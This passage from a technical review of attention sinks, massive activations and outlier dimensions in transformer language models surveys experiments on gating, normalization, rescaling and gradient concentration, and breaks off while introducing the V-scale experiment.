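| Input-dependent bias | rₖ + aₖ v′ | about 700 |
| Explicit key-value bias | (1 − aₖ) rₖ + aₖ v′ | about 200 |
| Scale factor | cₖ rₖ | about 140 |

The peak fell sharply only in the two versions that can shrink rₖ. Comparing the third and fourth versions is especially useful because both add the same kind of term, aₖ v′, and differ only in the factor 1 − aₖ. An and colleagues conclude that outliers act as an input-dependent scale factor. They found that explicit scaling had the same effect in a LLaMA-style model with 120 million parameters. The remaining peaks are above 100, so whether they count as massive depends on the median.

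Gu and colleagues separated the key from the value in their 60-million-parameter models. They counted a head as having a sink if a position received more than 30 per cent of the head's attention on average.

| Added to each head | Heads with a sink at the first token | Heads with a sink at the added key | Validation loss | Massive activations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.2% | – | 3.73 | yes |
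| Learned value only | 17.5% | – | 3.73 | yes |
| Learned key and value | 0.04% | 72.8% | 3.72 | no |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 0% | 73.3% | 3.72 | no |

A learned key was enough to prevent massive activations, and letting the model learn a value as well did not improve the loss. A learned value alone had almost no effect. This is strong evidence against the value-bias explanation, at least in models of this size.

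The other two explanations are closely related. If the extra value is zero, the output becomes (1 − aₖ) rₖ, which is ordinary attention multiplied by a scale factor. Although the key is fixed, its share of attention depends on each token's query, so a fixed key is one way to produce variable scaling. An and colleagues' last version shows that GPT-2 can work without the key if it has another way to scale its output.

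This may also explain why the zero key tried by Mingjie Sun and colleagues failed. A zero key always has an attention score of zero, so it can dominate only if all the real tokens score well below zero. With a learned key, a query can raise the extra slot's score directly.

Gu and colleagues also fixed the extra value at a nonzero vector and made it longer. The share of heads with a sink at the added key fell from 70 per cent at length 1 to 44 per cent at length 5 and 1.5 per cent at length 20. At that length, 26 per cent of heads had a sink at the first token instead, and massive activations had returned. The loss hardly changed. Attending strongly to the added key would have added a large constant to the models' output, so they formed a sink at the first token, where the value was small.

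Experiments on vision-language models, which process images as well as text, also suggest that a sink's key draws attention to it. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that eight random image tokens received 91 to 97 per cent of the attention within the image when given the key of a sink in the text. They received at most 9 per cent when given a random key of the same length.

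### Does the small constant still matter?

Sink tokens in trained language models do have small value vectors. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that, in five models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families, the median length of a sink's value vector was 5 to 30 per cent of the typical length in the same head. Chen and colleagues trace this to the value matrix, which maps the sink token's normalized vector almost to zero.

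For example, suppose that a sink receives 90 per cent of a head's attention and has a value vector of length 0.1, and that the other tokens would produce an output of length 1 without the sink. The sink reduces their contribution to length 0.1 and adds a constant of length 0.09. The main effect is the tenfold reduction, because the constant is tiny compared with the head's usual output. But the constant is nearly as large as the other tokens' remaining contribution, so it could still affect the result.

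*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by shrinking the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 while leaving its key unchanged. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector approached zero, so this model uses the constant.

They propose that the constant cancels noise. The value vectors of ordinary tokens tend to point in a shared direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, so many small attention weights can add up to an unwanted output in that direction. The sink's value vector points slightly the opposite way, with a similarity to them of about −0.2. When they set the sink's vector to zero, the outputs of nearly inactive heads moved towards the shared direction, as this explanation predicts.

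*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) also reports a benefit from the value part. Rotating the heads' outputs towards the sink's value vector improved performance in models that handle several kinds of input. But the rotation also moved attention from the sink to other tokens, which could explain some or all of the gain.

The damage in Llama-3.1-8B is hard to reconcile with the results from the 60-million-parameter models, which did equally well with and without a learned value. A useful constant may emerge only in larger models, or Llama-3.1-8B may rely on the constant only because its other weights developed alongside it. Training an 8-billion-parameter model with a learned key and a value fixed at zero would help decide between these explanations.

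## Do attention sinks let heads do nothing?

Attention sinks let many heads leave a token's vector almost unchanged, and far fewer heads form a sink when they have another way to do this. In a seven-billion-parameter model, adding an input-dependent gate to each head cut the share of heads with a sink from 46 to 6 per cent at the same perplexity. Massive activations are less closely tied to this function, since in some training runs they grew while the sinks almost disappeared.

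### The no-op hypothesis

A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no token is relevant to it. Spreading the attention evenly would add the average of the irrelevant tokens' value vectors to the residual stream. The head can avoid this by giving nearly all its attention to a token whose value vector is close to zero. The result is a *no-op*, an update so small that it barely changes the current token's vector.

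The idea is older than the term "attention sink". *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces it to several papers from 2019, one of which called the pattern "null attention".

In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) connected no-ops to outliers. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and recorded every value more than six standard deviations from the mean at the output of two late feed-forward blocks. This threshold is much lower than the one for massive activations, but these outliers also occur at particular tokens, with more than 97 per cent at separator tokens, periods and commas. The attention head that corresponds to the dimension with the most outliers gave almost all its attention to the same kinds of token, and their value vectors were small.

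Bondarenko and colleagues explain the link in four steps:

1. A head produces a no-op by attending to common tokens that carry little information and can have small value vectors.
2. This takes a large gap between the scores of those tokens and the scores of all the others. Softmax gives a token exactly zero weight only if the gap is infinite.
3. Normalization shrinks large values before they reach the attention block, so the feed-forward block in the previous layer has to produce a very large value to create the gap.
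4. Because the unwanted weights never reach zero, training keeps pushing the gap wider and the outliers higher.

They tested this account by changing the softmax. Their clipped softmax stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts them off at zero, so in one version, any weight below about 3 per cent becomes exactly zero. With this change, BERT's largest activation fell from about 735 to 20, with no loss in perplexity.

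The evidence on the fourth step is mixed. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), Guo, Pai and colleagues followed OLMo-7B through training and found that the first token's vector kept growing, as the hypothesis predicts. But when Shangwen Sun and colleagues extended the training of a 7B model from 100 to 200 billion tokens, its largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848, while the share of heads with a sink rose from 46 to 63 per cent. Sinks can therefore become more common without outliers growing.

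### Heads that switch on and off

If sinks produce no-ops, a head should have a sink on texts where it is useless and lose it on texts where it is useful. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2-7B that behaves this way (layer 16, head 25, counting from zero). It attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia articles, but to other parts of the text on code from GitHub. Setting the head's output to zero made predictions much worse on code but hardly affected them on Wikipedia. They call such a head "dormant" on Wikipedia and "active" on code.

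They chose this head because its two states are easy to interpret. Many other heads also change with the text, but the conditions are less clear.

Some heads switch on and off from one token to the next. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text. In their example, the marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest.

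To find out how this pattern develops, Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of 64 different characters. Three of these, "t", "e" and the space, were triggers, and the character after a trigger was a copy of the one before the trigger. After any other character, the next one was random, with probabilities that depended only on the current character. The feed-forward block learned these probabilities, and the attention head learned to copy. At non-trigger characters, the head attended mainly to the start marker. Setting the head's output to zero did not affect predictions at those characters, but it made the copying worse than a random guess.

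The sink kept strengthening after the model had almost perfected the task. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. When the marker's value vector is small, attending to it does less harm than attending to anything else, so training raises its attention score. As the marker receives more attention, what remains of its value vector does more harm, so training shrinks the vector further. In their mathematical model, the score grows as half the logarithm of training time if the value vector stays constant.

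OLMo-7B developed in a similar way. In layer 24, attention to the first token and to periods rose quickly to more than 90 per cent. The value vectors of these tokens then shrank between training steps 10,000 and 100,000. This is consistent with the feedback account, but the researchers did not intervene in OLMo's training to test it.

A sink must have a small value vector to produce a no-op, because when the sink takes nearly all of a head's attention, the head's output is nearly equal to that vector. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves this and notes that a head could also output almost nothing by mixing several values that cancel out. But a head that relied on cancellation would need a suitable mix of tokens in every text, whereas the first token is always available.

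The no-op is only approximate in Llama-3.1-8B, which makes some use of the first token's small value.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts the no-op hypothesis with the view that the sink stores information for later use. The first token is unlikely to store information about the rest of the text, because it cannot attend to later tokens. A period or line break in the middle of a text could store information about the text before it.

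### Why a sink is equivalent to a gate

Suppose a head sees 100 ordinary tokens, all with a score of 0, and a sink with a score of 8 and a value of zero. The sink's weight is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + 100) = 2,981 / 3,081 = 96.8%

The other tokens share the remaining 3.2 per cent, so the head outputs about 3 per cent of their average value.

If one ordinary token's score then rises to 12 while the sink's score stays the same, that token takes 98 per cent of the attention and the sink's share falls to about 2 per cent. The head, which was nearly off, now outputs almost exactly that token's value.

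The same calculation works for any set of scores. Let s₁, s₂, … be the scores of the ordinary tokens, v₁, v₂, … their values and b the score of the sink, and let Z be the sum of exp(sᵢ). Without the sink, the head would output

r = (sum of exp(sᵢ) vᵢ) / Z

The sink adds exp(b) to the denominator and nothing to the numerator, because its value is zero:

output = (sum of exp(sᵢ) vᵢ) / (Z + exp(b)) = r · Z / (Z + exp(b))

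Dividing the top and bottom of the last fraction by Z turns it into 1 / (1 + exp(b − log Z)). This is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

output = sigmoid(log Z − b) · r

A zero-value sink is therefore equivalent to a gate that multiplies the head's ordinary output. Log Z, the log-sum-exp of the scores, is close to the highest score when one token stands out. In the example, log Z rises from 4.6 to 12.0, and the gate opens from 0.03 to 0.98.

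Cheng, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks*, use this identity to include a sink without storing an extra token. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) also proves it and interprets b as a threshold. If a head's scores are low relative to b, the head writes little to the residual stream, but the relative weights of the ordinary tokens stay the same.

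GPT-OSS has such a gate built in. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), each of its heads has a learned sink score that is included in the softmax, and the model discards the sink's share of the attention. The score is the same for every token, but the gate still varies because log Z depends on the token and the text.

In most models the sink is a real token, so its score depends on the query and can vary. Guo and colleagues ended a short text with each of 128 random tokens in turn and measured the attention scores in layer 24 of OLMo. The sink's scores varied much less than other tokens' scores. The sink therefore sets a nearly fixed threshold in that layer, and whether a head switches on depends mostly on the scores of the other tokens.

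A sink's effect depends on the length of the text, unlike that of a separate gate. If every ordinary token has a score of 0, log Z is the logarithm of the number of tokens. A sink with a score of 8 then leaves the gate 3 per cent open at 100 tokens, half open at about 3,000 and 97 per cent open at 100,000. To keep the head off in a long text, the model has to give irrelevant tokens lower scores or the sink a higher one. Barbero and colleagues also expect these on-off patterns to blur eventually as texts get longer.

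### A task that requires a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink to succeed at one simple task, in which a head has to stay off until a trigger appears.

The input is a sequence of vectors. Three coordinates mark each token as the first token, the trigger or an ordinary token. The other coordinates hold random content, except in the first token, which has none. One trigger appears at a random position. The model has to output the average of the tokens so far at the trigger, including the trigger but not the first token, and zero everywhere else. The loss is the largest error at any position in any possible input, so a model cannot score well by being right most of the time.

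The theorem covers a single attention layer with one head and no feed-forward block or residual stream. If the loss is small enough, then on nearly every input the head puts nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger. A small enough loss makes both uses of "nearly" as strict as desired.

The proof begins with the first token, which can attend only to itself. The head must output zero there, so the token's value must be close to zero. At later positions before the trigger, the head must also output zero, even if it gives a substantial share of its attention to an ordinary token. Ran-Milo rules out the possibility that several tokens' values cancel out by considering a sequence with only the first token and one ordinary token. No other token can cancel the ordinary token's contribution there, so that contribution must be tiny. Adding more tokens can only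 lower its softmax weight, so its contribution must be tiny in longer sequences too. A token that gets substantial attention must therefore have a value close to zero.

That causes an error at the trigger, because the head uses the same value matrix at every position. A token with a value close to zero contributes almost nothing to the average the head must compute there. If such tokens occur with non-negligible probability, some pairs of them must differ clearly in one content coordinate. Swapping one for the other changes the correct average, but the change in value barely affects the head's output.

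The swap could still change how much the trigger attends to itself. But this only moves the output along the trigger's value vector, and Ran-Milo shows that the correct answer can always change in some other direction. The head therefore has to keep the values of ordinary tokens large and avoid attending to those tokens until the trigger appears. Before the trigger, that attention can only go to the first token. A similar argument applies to positions after the trigger, where the head also has to avoid attending to the trigger.

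The result depends on softmax. Ran-Milo constructed a head that solves the same task perfectly without a sink by using ReLU instead of softmax. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. At position i, each attention weight is ReLU(score) / (i − 1), and the weights do not have to add up to one. Every score is 0 unless the current token is the trigger. At the trigger, the first token's score is 0 and every other token's score is 1, which produces exactly the average required.

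Small trained models behaved as the theorem predicts. A one-layer softmax model put almost all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger, and a ReLU model put almost none on that token. Guo and colleagues had seen the same contrast in their copying task.

Ran-Milo's result for multi-layer models is weaker. It guarantees a strong sink at some position in at least one layer, and it still assumes an attention-only model. In experiments with residual connections, a model with four layers and four heads per layer solved the task even though one head had no sink.

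The theorem does not show that language models need sinks, because a language model can tolerate small errors and may have other ways to compute the same thing. An architecture with a gate or an extra zero-value key avoids the problem, because the weights on real tokens no longer have to add up to a fixed amount. The theorem also does not require massive activations, since the input already marks the first token with an ordinary value of 1.

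### Replacing the sink with a gate

If a sink works as a gate, a model with built-in gates should need few sinks. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested this by training LLaMA-style 7B models on 100 billion tokens each, with different gates on the attention output. Some gates depended on the token's current hidden state. Others had learned values that were the same for every input, or depended only on the token's position or starting vector.

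| Gate | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Depends on hidden state, one per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Depends on hidden state, one per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Depends on hidden state, one for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed, one per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Fixed, one per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
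| Fixed, one for all heads | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
| Depends on position only | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Depends on starting vector only | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Sinks became rare only when each head or channel had its own gate that depended on the current hidden state, as the no-op hypothesis predicts. A fixed gate can weaken a head permanently, but it can't switch the head off for one token and on for the next. If all heads share one gate, it can vary with the text but must turn them all up or down together. Earlier work found that a learned scale factor shrinks outliers in GPT-2, and these results extend that finding to a much larger model.

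The experiment does not show that the gates turn off the same heads that would otherwise have formed sinks. Comparing the two models head by head would not show this either, because corresponding heads in separately trained models can have different functions. A better test would check whether a head's gate closes when its attention scores indicate that no token is relevant.

Sinks and massive activations did not always decrease together. About 31 per cent of heads had a sink in both the model with a single gate that depended on the hidden state and the model with a gate that depended on the starting vector, but the largest activation was 316 in the first and 1,966 in the second. Fixed gates roughly halved the largest activation but hardly changed the number of sinks.

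### Sinks and the length of the training text

Shangwen Sun and colleagues separated the two phenomena more sharply by counting only predictions at later positions in some training runs. Normally, a model learns to predict every token in a text, including the early ones with little text before them.

| Positions counted in training | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
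| 1–256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1–1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1–4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024–5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048–4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048–6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Leaving out the early positions cut the share of heads with a sink to between 1 and 13 per cent, but the largest activation grew to between 2 and 11 times its usual size. Massive activations therefore cannot exist only to create sinks. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen and Yao, 2026) links sinks to massive activations through training, where sinks concentrate gradients, but this is unlikely to cause such large activations in models with so few sinks.

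Losing the sinks did not clearly make the models worse. The model with the fewest sinks had a slightly higher perplexity, 10.6, but it learned from only about half as many predictions per text as the usual model. The model trained on positions 2,048 to 6,144 learned from about as many predictions as usual and reached a perplexity of 10.0.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby words. They found that heads with a sink attend mostly to tokens close to the current one, and the first token gives these heads an easy way to reduce the influence of distant text. This does not fully explain the result, because nearby words still matter for predicting the 2,000th token of a text.

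Averaging may offer another explanation. When a head spreads its attention evenly over thousands of tokens, the differences between their values largely cancel out, so its output is nearly constant and other parts of the model can learn to compensate for it. With only a few tokens to average, the output varies much more, so a sink is more useful to a head that has to work at early positions. Measuring how evenly the heads spread their attention in the models without sinks would test this idea.

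### How doing nothing could help a deep model

Attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing can make their vectors hard to tell apart. Residual connections and feed-forward blocks counteract this. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also help, because a head that attends to the first token passes on little from the rest of the text.

They measure mixing by how much a small change to one token's starting vector can affect another token's final vector. They derive an upper bound by multiplying the attention weights along each path the change can take through the layers and adding up the results. If sinks leave only 10 per cent of the attention for ordinary tokens, a path with three attention steps between tokens carries at most 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or a thousandth, of the full effect. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token can change how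 much attention it gets.

To test the idea in Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a text, for example "greatest" to "best". The change had a limited effect on the other tokens' vectors when the text included the start marker. When they removed the marker, the sink disappeared, attention spread more evenly and the word change had a much larger effect.

This result fits the argument, but removing the marker can damage a model in other ways. Barbero and colleagues also trained models with about 120 million parameters on text that always began with a marker. When they removed the marker from one model's input, the share of heads with a sink fell from 91 per cent to almost zero and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A change to one word might spread further in a model that has largely stopped working, whether or not sinks normally limit that spread.

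If sinks limit mixing, larger models should need more of them, because they have more layers and heads through which information can spread. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token more than 80 per cent of their attention does increase with size:

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
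| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

The simple no-op hypothesis could also explain this pattern, because a model with 16,000 heads may have more specialized ones, each irrelevant to most tokens.

Barbero and colleagues also predicted that training on longer texts would produce more sinks. In models with about 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent after training on texts of 128 tokens and much more common after training on longer ones. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found about as many sinks with texts of 256 tokens as with texts of 4,096, but their models were much larger and trained on 20 times as much text in total. In the small models, sinks became more common as training went on, so the number in the larger models may already have levelled off.

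The runs that left out early positions are harder to reconcile with the argument. Those models learned only from predictions that followed a long text, where over-mixing should be most severe, yet they formed the fewest sinks and generally performed as well as the others. Sinks may still limit mixing in ordinary models, but these models must have performed well without relying much on them.

The small models also provide little evidence that more sinks come with better predictions. Between 28 and 91 per cent of heads had a sink, depending on how Barbero and colleagues joined documents and used the start marker in training. The loss stayed between 2.67 and 2.70 as long as the model ran with the marker it was trained with.

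*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) proposes that sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations reduce mixing between the sink and the ordinary tokens. In its main experiment, the sinks disappeared when massive activations were removed entirely, but came back when the sink token's value vector was removed as well. This suggests that massive activations help by keeping the sink from passing on unwanted information, so they are no longer needed once its value vector is gone.

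Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, also link massive activations to the mixing of information between tokens. They propose that a model mixes tokens broadly in its early layers, limits mixing in its middle layers and makes selective refinements in its final layers. The middle phase roughly matches the layers in which LLaMA2-7B has massive activations.

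The ICML paper also says that gates remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. In the 7B experiments, that was true only of the single gate shared by all heads. Gates on each head or channel removed most of the sinks too. The paper's account also doesn't explain the largest peaks. The models with few sinks had activations of up to 42,365, even though the first token passes on little information anyway when few heads attend to it.

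## Do outliers keep training stable?

Outliers appear to help ordinary transformers train stably, but gates can take over much of that function. A two-billion-parameter model failed to train when researchers capped its activations at 100, but the same model with gated attention trained almost normally with a cap of 10. But very large activations can also cause instability in low-precision training.

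The two main explanations for how outliers could help are that a large value can shrink the rest of a vector during normalization, and that it can limit the gradients that flow back through an attention sink. A gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in a number, and training uses gradients to adjust the weights. The shrinking happens every time the model runs, so it could be useful both during and after training, but limiting gradients can only help during training because a finished model doesn't compute them.

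### How one large value rescales the others

Qiu and colleagues call the first effect "outlier-driven rescaling". One large entry makes RMSNorm shrink all the others. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, and all but one of them equal 1:

| Remaining entry | Root-mean-square size | Other entries after division | Remaining entry after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 64 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 45 |
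| 200 | 3.28 | 0.30 | 61 |

RMSNorm's learned weights can make the whole vector smaller, which the division alone can't do because its result always has a root-mean-square size of 1. In a 24-billion-parameter model, Qiu and colleagues found that dimension 304 was large at nearly every token and had a weight as low as 0.004, while most other weights were close to 1. With that weight, the 61 in the example becomes 0.24, less than the ordinary entries. The next block then receives a much smaller vector, with almost nothing left of the outlier.

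If dimension 304 carried important information about the token, such a low weight would remove most of it. Qiu and colleagues therefore conclude that the dimension mainly sets the scale of the other dimensions. They compare it to an attention sink, which receives a lot of attention but has a small value vector.

They also derive a general limit. If the outlier's share of the vector's length is r, the largest learned weight is W and the outlier's weight is at most εW, then

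RMS of the output ≤ W · √(1 − r² + ε²r²)

When ε is tiny, the limit falls towards zero as the outlier grows. For the outlier of 200, r is 0.95 and the limit is about 0.30 W.

An outlier can affect how RMSNorm scales the other activations even if it has the same value at every token. RMSNorm normally turns a vector of ones and a vector of twos into the same output. If both vectors also contain an outlier of 200, the ones become 0.30 and the twos become 0.54, so the difference in size is still available to the next block.

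A low weight alone does not prove that the model uses the outlier for rescaling. The model might have learned the low weight to protect later blocks from a large value that arose for another reason. The effect is also much weaker in a 51-million-parameter model studied in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. There, the dimension with the massive activation had a weight of 0.69, compared with a typical weight of about 1.25. Other large dimensions had similarly reduced weights.

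### Limiting outliers during training

Qiu and colleagues tested the rescaling explanation by training models with two billion parameters on 120 billion tokens each. They limited outliers in three ways, with and without gated attention:

| Change | Standard attention: largest activation | Standard attention: final loss | Gated attention: largest activation | Gated attention: final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
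| None | 6,000 | 1.964 | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Activations capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Activations capped at 100 | – | diverged | not reported | not reported |
| Activations capped at 10 | – | diverged | 10 | 1.960 |
| Sigmoid in feed-forward blocks | 1,300 | 1.975 | 800 | 1.955 |
| DyT instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 | 32 | 2.041 |

"Diverged" means that training broke down instead of settling at a low loss. With standard attention, even the cap of 1,000 caused frequent spikes in the loss and left it 0.006 higher, a 0.6 per cent increase in perplexity. With gated attention, a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003.

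Qiu and colleagues conclude that training becomes unstable mainly when a cap disrupts rescaling in attention, and that outlier dimensions make a smaller contribution to performance. The first conclusion has stronger support, because it rests on some runs diverging while others trained almost normally. The paper gives only one loss for each setting, so differences of 0.001 to 0.003 could be chance variation between runs.

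Some of the instability under capping could also come from blocked gradients rather than from the loss of the outliers. An ordinary cap gives the same output for every value above the limit, so no gradient passes back through a capped value.

The sigmoid experiment limits outliers less directly. In the feed-forward blocks, Qiu and colleagues replaced SiLU, whose output can grow without limit, with a sigmoid, whose output stays between 0 and 1. This raised the loss by 0.011 with standard attention but lowered it by 0.002 with gated attention. The sigmoid may therefore be worse only when the model has to produce large values to rescale its activations.

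Dynamic Tanh (DyT) removes rescaling between dimensions altogether. It computes

DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

separately for each dimension, where α, β and γ are learned. A large value in one dimension therefore can't shrink the others. Qiu and colleagues tried four learning rates, which control the size of each training step, and the model converged only at the lowest, 0.0005. Its loss was 0.252 higher than the standard model's, which corresponds to 29 per cent higher perplexity. (The paper gives the gap as 0.259, but that is the difference from the model with gated attention.)

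This comparison probably exaggerates the value of outliers, because the standard model's learning rate was more than eight times the DyT model's. A model trained at a much lower learning rate may learn less from the same amount of text. Still, the DyT model was less stable, since its training failed at higher learning rates.

Adding gates recovered most of the lost performance. With gated attention, the DyT model could train at the standard learning rate, although it did best at about half that rate. When Qiu and colleagues also added a gate after each DyT step, the training loss fell to 1.969, only 0.005 above the standard model's. The largest activation was 53, compared with 6,000 in the standard model. A model can therefore train well without RMSNorm or very large activations if it has other ways to rescale.

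They also replaced softmax attention with linear attention, which does not force the attention weights to add up to one. The largest activation fell to 510 and the loss to 1.933. Massive activations disappeared, but outlier dimensions remained. The two types of attention differ in other ways too, so the lower loss does not show that removing massive activations helped.

### Other ways to rescale

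If models form outliers in order to rescale other values, they should form smaller ones when they have another way to do it. Qiu and colleagues tested two additions. The first, PreAffine, multiplies each dimension by a learned number before normalization:

PreAffine(x) = RMSNorm(λ₁ ⊙ x)

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The model can make one entry of λ₁ large instead of keeping a large value in the residual stream. The outlier then appears only inside the normalization step.

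In a trained model, the entry of λ₁ for dimension 1326 was 7.19, while the weight applied after normalization was 0.06. The model had learned to enlarge this dimension before normalization and remove most of it afterward. This is stronger evidence for rescaling than a low weight alone, because the enlargement mainly serves to shrink the other dimensions.

The second addition, GatedNorm, puts a gate after normalization:

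y = RMSNorm(x)
g = sigmoid(W_up · SiLU(W_down · y))
output = g ⊙ y

The matrix W_down compresses the vector to a small number of values, such as 16, and W_up expands them again. The sigmoid then gives each dimension its own factor between 0 and 1. In the two-billion-parameter model, this adds 3.7 million parameters, about 0.2 per cent of the total. The researchers made the feed-forward blocks slightly narrower to compensate.

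| Two-billion-parameter model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention, GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| Gated attention, sigmoid, PreAffine | 150 | 1.952 |
| Gated attention, sigmoid, GatedNorm | 280 | 1.948 |
| Linear attention | 510 | 1.933 |
| Linear attention, GatedNorm | 110 | 1.929 |
| Mix of linear and gated softmax attention | 1,100 | 1.921 |
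| The same mix, GatedNorm | 780 | 1.918 |

Both additions lowered the largest activation and the loss in every comparison. But the smaller outliers may not have caused the lower loss. Another version of GatedNorm scaled the whole vector by a single factor. This version reduced outlier dimensions about as much as using a separate factor for each dimension, but its loss stayed close to that of the model without GatedNorm. This suggests that rescaling can replace the outliers, but that the loss improves because each dimension is controlled separately.

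Qiu and colleagues also tested larger models, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens and a 24-billion-parameter model on 500 billion. All versions used gated attention. The table shows average scores on 11 tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and languages other than English.

| Version | 7B | 24B | 24B with 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention only | 41.73 | 52.71 | 51.23 |
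| With PreAffine | 42.85 | 52.99 | 50.23 |
| With GatedNorm | 43.11 | 54.79 | 53.56 |

GatedNorm gave the best average in each case. More than a third of its advantage in the unquantized 24B model came from one mathematics test, where the score rose from 53.92 to 62.70. PreAffine lost the most from quantization, probably because it still creates large values inside the normalization step.

Outliers also changed differently over training in each model. In the 24B model with gated attention only, they grew rapidly early in training and shrank slowly as the learning rate fell. With PreAffine, they rose during the first tenth of training and then dropped quickly. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model relied on outliers until λ₁ had grown large enough to replace them. With GatedNorm, there was no early surge.

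These experiments don't show whether rescaling matters more during training or in the finished model. A higher final loss could mean that training went badly, that the finished model lacks a useful operation, or both. An experiment could separate these by training a model normally, then gradually removing its outliers late in training while the other weights can still adapt.

A later abstract, for Qiu and colleagues' *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, describes outliers as essential mechanisms for rescaling. The results support a narrower claim, that rescaling is useful and some models use outliers to do it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate why training needs rescaling.

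### How an attention sink collects gradients

The second explanation starts with how training sends information backwards through a model. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao point out that attention carries gradients in the opposite direction to values. A small change in the sink's value vector vₛ changes a head's output at token t by aₜₛ times as much, where aₜₛ is token t's attention weight on the sink. If gₜ is the gradient at that output, the gradient for the sink's value vector is

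gradient(vₛ) = sum of aₜₛ gₜ over token s and all later tokens

Suppose that 2,048 tokens each give the sink 60 per cent of their attention. If their gradients are identical, the sink's value vector receives about 1,230 times the gradient of a single token. If the gradients have the same length but unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the total is typically about 27 times the gradient of a single token. An ordinary token would receive much less, because all the ordinary tokens share the remaining 40 per cent of the attention.

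Chen, Lin and Yao call this concentration a "gradient sink". They measured gradients at the input to the attention blocks in models they had trained and in four released models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. Most of the excess came through the keys and values, especially the values. None came through the first token's query, because this token can attend only to itself, whatever its query is.

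### Why a large vector reduces the gradient

RMSNorm passes back a smaller gradient when its input vector is larger. If every entry of the input becomes ten times as large, the normalized output stays the same. The same small change to the input then affects the output a tenth as much, so the gradient is also a tenth as large.

The exact formula comes from differentiating RMSNorm. Let R be the root-mean-square size of x, n the number of dimensions and wᵢ the learned weight for dimension i. Since the derivative of R with respect to xⱼ is xⱼ / (nR),

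∂yᵢ / ∂xⱼ = (wᵢ / R) · (δᵢⱼ − xᵢxⱼ / (nR²))

where δᵢⱼ is 1 when i and j are equal and 0 otherwise. The expression in the second bracket removes the part of a change that points along x and can't make the remaining part longer. It follows that

length of gradient before RMSNorm ≤ (largest |w| / R) × length of gradient after RMSNorm

In the earlier example, the two massive activations of 2,600 and 1,500 raise the vector's root-mean-square size from about 0.2 to about 47. If the learned weights stay the same, this lowers the limit on the gradient by a factor of about 235.

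Measurements by Chen, Lin and Yao fit this account. The attention branch amplified gradients most at tokens with massive activations, and RMSNorm then shrank those gradients most strongly. The total gradient in the residual stream usually changed little across the block. Keeping gradients steady is useful only during training, so it can't explain why a trained LLaMA2-7B breaks down when its massive activations are set to zero.

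### The V-scale experiment

If models form massive activations to control large gradients, reducing the gradients in another way should make the massive activations smaller. Chen, Lin and Yao tested this with V-scale, which changes each value vector before attention uses it:

scaled v = v · |v|² / (|v|² + C)

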